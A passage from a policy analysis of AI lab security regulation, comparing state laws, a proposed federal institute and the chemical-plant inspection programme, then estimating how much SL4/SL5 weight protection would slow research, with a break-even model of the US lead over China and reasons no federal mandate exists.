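The state laws do not fit neatly in any row of the table. Their enforcement matches the top rows because a state can punish a lab for breaking its plan, but their standards match the bottom rows because the lab writes that plan itself. Europe's law belongs higher up because a regulator can reject the plan, but its standard is too vague to fully deserve RAND's "high" for security.

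For the top row, Mitch and colleagues imagine a new institute in the Commerce Department. Developers would register their models, the institute would sort them by risk, and each developer would submit a security plan for approval. After that would come inspections, quarterly risk reports and attacks by government testers. The institute could publicise failures, impose rising fines and suspend a company's operations.

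Mitch and colleagues found too little public data to tell which existing systems produce the best security, and few of their 17 interviews were with current lab employees. They had better evidence that companies need outside checks. When the health department began auditing firms that had been assessing their own protection of patient data, it found many lacked basic safeguards. In 2019 the Pentagon audited contractors that had vouched for their own cybersecurity and found some without multifactor login. A state law that relies on a lab's account of its own compliance is likely to leave similar gaps undetected.

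Inspecting labs should be easier than inspecting hospitals. The health rules cover more than a million organisations, and the office enforcing them once had only 60 investigators. A rule for frontier labs would cover perhaps a dozen companies, so a small team could visit each one every year. Recruiting would be the hard part, because labs pay people who understand both AI clusters and foreign intelligence services far more than the government does.

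### How chemical plants were inspected and punished

The closest precedent among RAND's case studies is the programme that protected American chemical plants from terrorists. It was designed to stop theft and sabotage, and its approach could suit labs with very different buildings and networks. The process had five steps:

1. A plant holding more than a set quantity of a dangerous chemical reported it, and the government decided whether the site was high-risk.
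2. A high-risk plant assessed its own weak points.
3. It wrote a plan to meet 18 security goals, such as deterring theft, controlling access and protecting computers. The government set the goals, and the plant chose how to reach them.
4. Government staff reviewed the plan, inspected the site and helped to correct weaknesses.
5. A plant that fell short had to fix the faults by a deadline. If it failed to, the government could fine it for each day of delay and eventually order it to stop operating.

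For a lab, computing power or test results could replace the quantity of chemicals in the first step. One goal might be to stop an SL4 attacker from copying the weights within two months. One lab could meet it with an air gap and another with a hardware cap on outgoing data, and inspectors would test whether each method worked. Setting a goal would avoid writing today's best technique into law, but it would give labs more room to argue that a weak plan was good enough.

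The state laws most clearly lack the fifth step. A fine of $1 million might not persuade a lab to slow its research, but an order to stop using its best model would take away the lead it was trying to protect. Regulators in RAND's case studies rarely went that far and mostly used the threat of punishment to get faults fixed.

The chemical programme also shows how a mandate can become ineffective. An official review found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for plants in more than ten years. A delay that long would make a rule for AI labs useless, since OpenAI's models went from always failing the UK's hardest network test to always passing it within months. In 2023, Congress let the programme's legal authority expire, so CISA could no longer enforce the standards.

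## What high security costs in research speed

A law requiring SL4 or SL5 would slow the labs it protected. Published estimates range from a 10% slowdown to a pause that might last years, but these are informed guesses.

### Where the time goes

High security slows the cycle of trying an idea, looking at the result and trying again. Behind an air gap, a researcher can't look up an error message online, and someone has to screen new software before the researcher can install it. If a task requires access to the model weights, a second person has to read the code before it runs. A colleague who has already solved the same problem may not be allowed to say so. New staff wait for vetting before they start on the most important work, and a training run confined to one site can't use spare chips at another.

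Approval delays mostly hurt quick, exploratory work. If approval took an hour, for example, a four-hour experiment would take five hours, and a researcher running such experiments one after another would complete 20% fewer. A three-week training run would take only 0.2% longer. A lab can reduce these delays by hiring more reviewers or approving a whole type of experiment at once. Confining training to one site mainly hurts the largest runs, and extra reviewers wouldn't help with that.

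OpenAI ran into some of these problems in 2025. It kept internal systems offline unless they had explicit approval for internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which drew on Financial Times reporting. SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the same reporting, said the restrictions made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person recalled that "you either had everything or nothing". The company later gave more people access to the parts they needed, so some of the slowdown evidently came from a crude first version of the rules.

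A lab can start adjusting to high security before it needs it. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short essay for a lab's chief information security officer, proposes asking staff for consent to track which websites they rely on, then arranging offline substitutes such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. The lab could also try out a secure way of working with the weights while researchers can still go back to the old one. If it waits until the threat is urgent, it will have to force everyone onto whatever system it can build quickly.

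### Guesses from 10% to a pause of years

The 10% figure comes from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, where it is an example to support an argument. He did not derive it from anything.

The most pessimistic estimate comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach abilities for which the old policy called for protection against state-backed attackers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gave his own view that there was no plausible way to have that protection ready in time except by pausing AI development, "potentially for years", or by putting security so far ahead of other work that the effect would be similar.

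Karnofsky had worked for more than a year on how Anthropic would meet its own standards, so he knows the practical problems better than most outsiders. He also works for a company that would rather not stop its research. His estimate and Aschenbrenner's could both be right, because Karnofsky was describing a rush to build the defences and Aschenbrenner was describing the slowdown from working under them. A lab might lose a year or more to rebuilding and then do research 10% more slowly.

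Other forecasts give timelines for reaching SL5 but no figure for how much research would slow down in the meantime. Dean allowed 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5, and Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to switch on SL5 within six months, after years of preparation.

None of these estimates is based on a comparison of research teams before and after a security change. Classified research, chip design and trading firms would be natural places to look for one. Aschenbrenner mentions trading firms only to show that companies can keep valuable secrets, and he doesn't estimate how much secrecy slows their work. Even an estimate from a trading firm would probably understate the slowdown at SL5, since these firms aren't trying to withstand a top-priority operation by a foreign state.

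### The argument for a common rule

Aschenbrenner's argument has five steps:

1. Serious security slows a lab's research, say by 10%.
2. A lab that accepts this alone loses ground to rivals that don't.
3. American labs are well ahead of foreign ones, so the country can afford to move at 90% of its present speed.
4. Without security, foreign rivals take everything and the country keeps none of its lead.
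5. The country is therefore better off if every lab accepts the slowdown, even though each has a reason to refuse.

He called this a "tragedy of the commons", and a rule that binds every lab is the obvious remedy.

If a lab is one month ahead of an American competitor and security slows its research by 10% for a year, it loses 1.2 months and ends the year behind. If China stole its model, the lab's position against that competitor would not change. The lab would bear the whole burden of better security, while much of the benefit would go to the country.

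Google DeepMind (2025) also called lab security a "collective-action problem", but its reason was that one company's precautions lose much of their value to society if others don't take them too. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* makes a similar point about some safeguards. Suppose three labs have equally good models and each faces an independent 50% chance of theft. The chance that a thief gets at least one model is 87.5%. If one lab cuts its own risk to 10%, the overall chance falls only to 77.5%. If all three do, it falls to 27.1%.

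Anthropic has built this reasoning into its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry once models can fully automate AI research. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level alone, and some of its commitments apply only if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the previous policy had presented some of the industry-wide recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments. The current policy is strong evidence for the second step, because in it a leading lab declines to guarantee this level of security while its rivals do without it.

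Karnofsky thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's slowdown as an opportunity. He therefore doesn't see the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them would like to slow down but none dares to go first. He had made the same case in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. If he is right, a voluntary pact would probably fail as soon as it became burdensome. A law could still bind everyone, but Congress would have to pass it over the opposition of companies that want to race.

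### Reasons to doubt the bargain

Keeping 90% of a lead is better than keeping none, but both figures are doubtful. If Karnofsky is right about the delay, the country would keep far less than 90%.

The other figure assumes that everything leaks at once. Harris and Harris similarly write that until the labs are secure "there is no lead for us to lose". That is probably too strong, because one of Reuters' sources on the cryptography pause cited estimates that Chinese models were 90 days behind. Chinese developers would probably be closer if they received every American advance immediately, although a shortage of chips could still hold them back.

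If those estimates are right, a lead this short is also an argument against slowing down. Chinese developers got that close through some mix of their own research, distillation and perhaps theft, and protecting the weights would stop only the theft. A 25% slowdown lasting a year would use up a three-month lead even if nobody stole anything. American labs have stronger models than the ones they sell, so the gap in unreleased models may be wider, but outsiders can't measure it.

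High security may slow safety research more than capabilities research. Much safety research involves probing the strongest available model, retraining it to see what changes, and studying its internal workings. Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, research on a model's internal workings must take place inside the weight enclaves, where only tested and signed code can run. Training must happen there too, but a lab can approve a training program once and run it for weeks, while a safety researcher may want to run new code every day.

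Aschenbrenner would reply that security gives the leading lab time for safety work. He thinks a lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin for caution, while one to two months leaves none. This is a good reply if the lab uses its lead to be careful, which security doesn't guarantee.

Burdensome security requirements also give labs a reason to understate what their models can do. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced the company to pause or slow down. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models had not crossed them, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. A law that tied burdensome security requirements to a model's abilities would create the same pressure unless someone outside the lab did the testing.

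AI workers could reduce how much high security slows research. Dean expected automation to let a lab restrict its secrets to far fewer people. In the draft standard, AI models run research experiments inside the air gap, in confined areas outside the enclaves. AI reviewers could also check code at any hour, which might cut an hour's wait to a few minutes. Labs already use AI heavily in their own research, as OpenAI described in a September 2026 blog post covered in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). But the lab would have to trust the AI reviewers, and if AI makes research faster, each week of delay means more lost progress.

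### A break-even calculation

This illustrative model uses invented probabilities. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and both would otherwise progress at the same speed for a year. Without strong security, theft has a 50% chance of erasing the whole lead. Strong security cuts that chance to 10% but slows American research by a fraction *s*.

- Expected lead after a year without security: 0.5 × 6 = 3 months
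- Expected lead with security: 0.9 × (6 − 12*s*) months
- The two are equal when *s* = 2/9, or about 22%.

Security increases the expected lead if it slows research by less than about 22%, or 2.7 months over the year. With Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown, the expected lead is 4.3 months, compared with 3 without security. If the starting lead is three months, security helps only if the slowdown is less than about 11%. A 10% slowdown then leaves an expected lead of 1.6 months, barely more than the 1.5 without security.

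If *p* is the chance of theft without security and *q* the chance with it, the general formula is:

break-even slowdown = (lead ÷ time horizon) × (*p* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

| Starting lead | Security cuts theft from 50% to 30% | From 50% to 10% | From 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7% | 11% | 22% |
| 6 months | 14% | 22% | 44% |
| 12 months | 29% | 44% | 89% |

The last column is for readers who believe what lab insiders told Harris and Harris, that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. No lab or government has publicly confirmed this claim. A full-year pause is a 100% slowdown, so it fails in every cell of the table.

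The break-even point can rise or fall with different assumptions. If the theft happens on the first day and the American lab continues at its slower speed, China pulls ahead, and the break-even point for a six-month lead drops from 22% to 20%. But if Chinese developers partly depend on copying American models, a slowdown in the United States also slows them. If they lose half as much speed as the Americans do, the break-even point doubles to 44%. The calculation counts only the lead over China. A terrorist group or criminal gang could do great harm with a stolen model without catching up with anyone, which makes security worth more than the table suggests.

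### Does lost speed explain the lack of a federal mandate?

Officials have said they don't want to slow the industry down, but mostly when discussing rules other than security requirements. When Trump called off the signing of his executive order in May 2026, he told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026). Vice President JD Vance had said that week that the administration was trying to balance safety against innovation. The order concerned voluntary testing of models, not protection of their weights. Trump may also have had other reasons for the delay, since some sources told Nextgov that several technology executives could not attend the ceremony (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026).

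Karnofsky's impression from policy discussions was that the people involved cared "enormously" about whether safety practices would slow the industry. The most direct evidence on weights is the clause in section 1513 of the 2026 defence act about the downside of slowing AI development. The section covers only contractors, but the clause shows that lawmakers considered this trade-off.

Another possible explanation is a general dislike of regulation. Trump had promised to undo Biden's AI safety rules, and the White House has opposed state laws on the grounds that they could curb growth. This dislike is hard to separate from a concern about speed, since speed is one of the main reasons the administration gives for deregulating. But it can't explain everything, because the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

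Industry influence probably mattered too. PYMNTS reported that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, were among those who raised concerns before Trump dropped the May order. But the companies don't all want the same thing. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, Kahn reported. Anthropic says third-party oversight of all the relevant developers is probably the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations. Lobbying better explains why a particular order got weaker than why the government hasn't taken up these suggestions.

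A shortage of expertise in government could explain delays, such as the Pentagon's apparent failure to publish the section 1513 framework by early December. It is a weaker explanation for why no mandate exists, because Congress could set a broad duty first and let the NSA help work out the details.

Low perceived threat is the explanation that best fits the record. Officials have had no confirmed theft of frontier weights to respond to, and they have acted fastest when a model's abilities alarmed them. In the June order and the NSA's cryptography request, they accepted serious disruption to the labs. In the model above, an official who puts the yearly chance of theft at 20% would accept a slowdown of only about 6% to protect a six-month lead. Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown would be acceptable to an official who puts the chance at 50%, but not to this one. Harris and Harris quote a former executive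 of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit who thought that if legislators knew how compromised one lab might be, they would want to "shut this all down", by which he meant moving the most sensitive research out of the companies.

Some security duties are missing even though they wouldn't slow research, so concern about speed can't explain their absence. A lab could report a theft of its weights within 72 hours, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, or tell the government how it protects them, as the revoked Biden order required, without delaying its experiments. Concern about speed is a much better explanation for the lack of an SL5 requirement, which could set a lab's research back by months.
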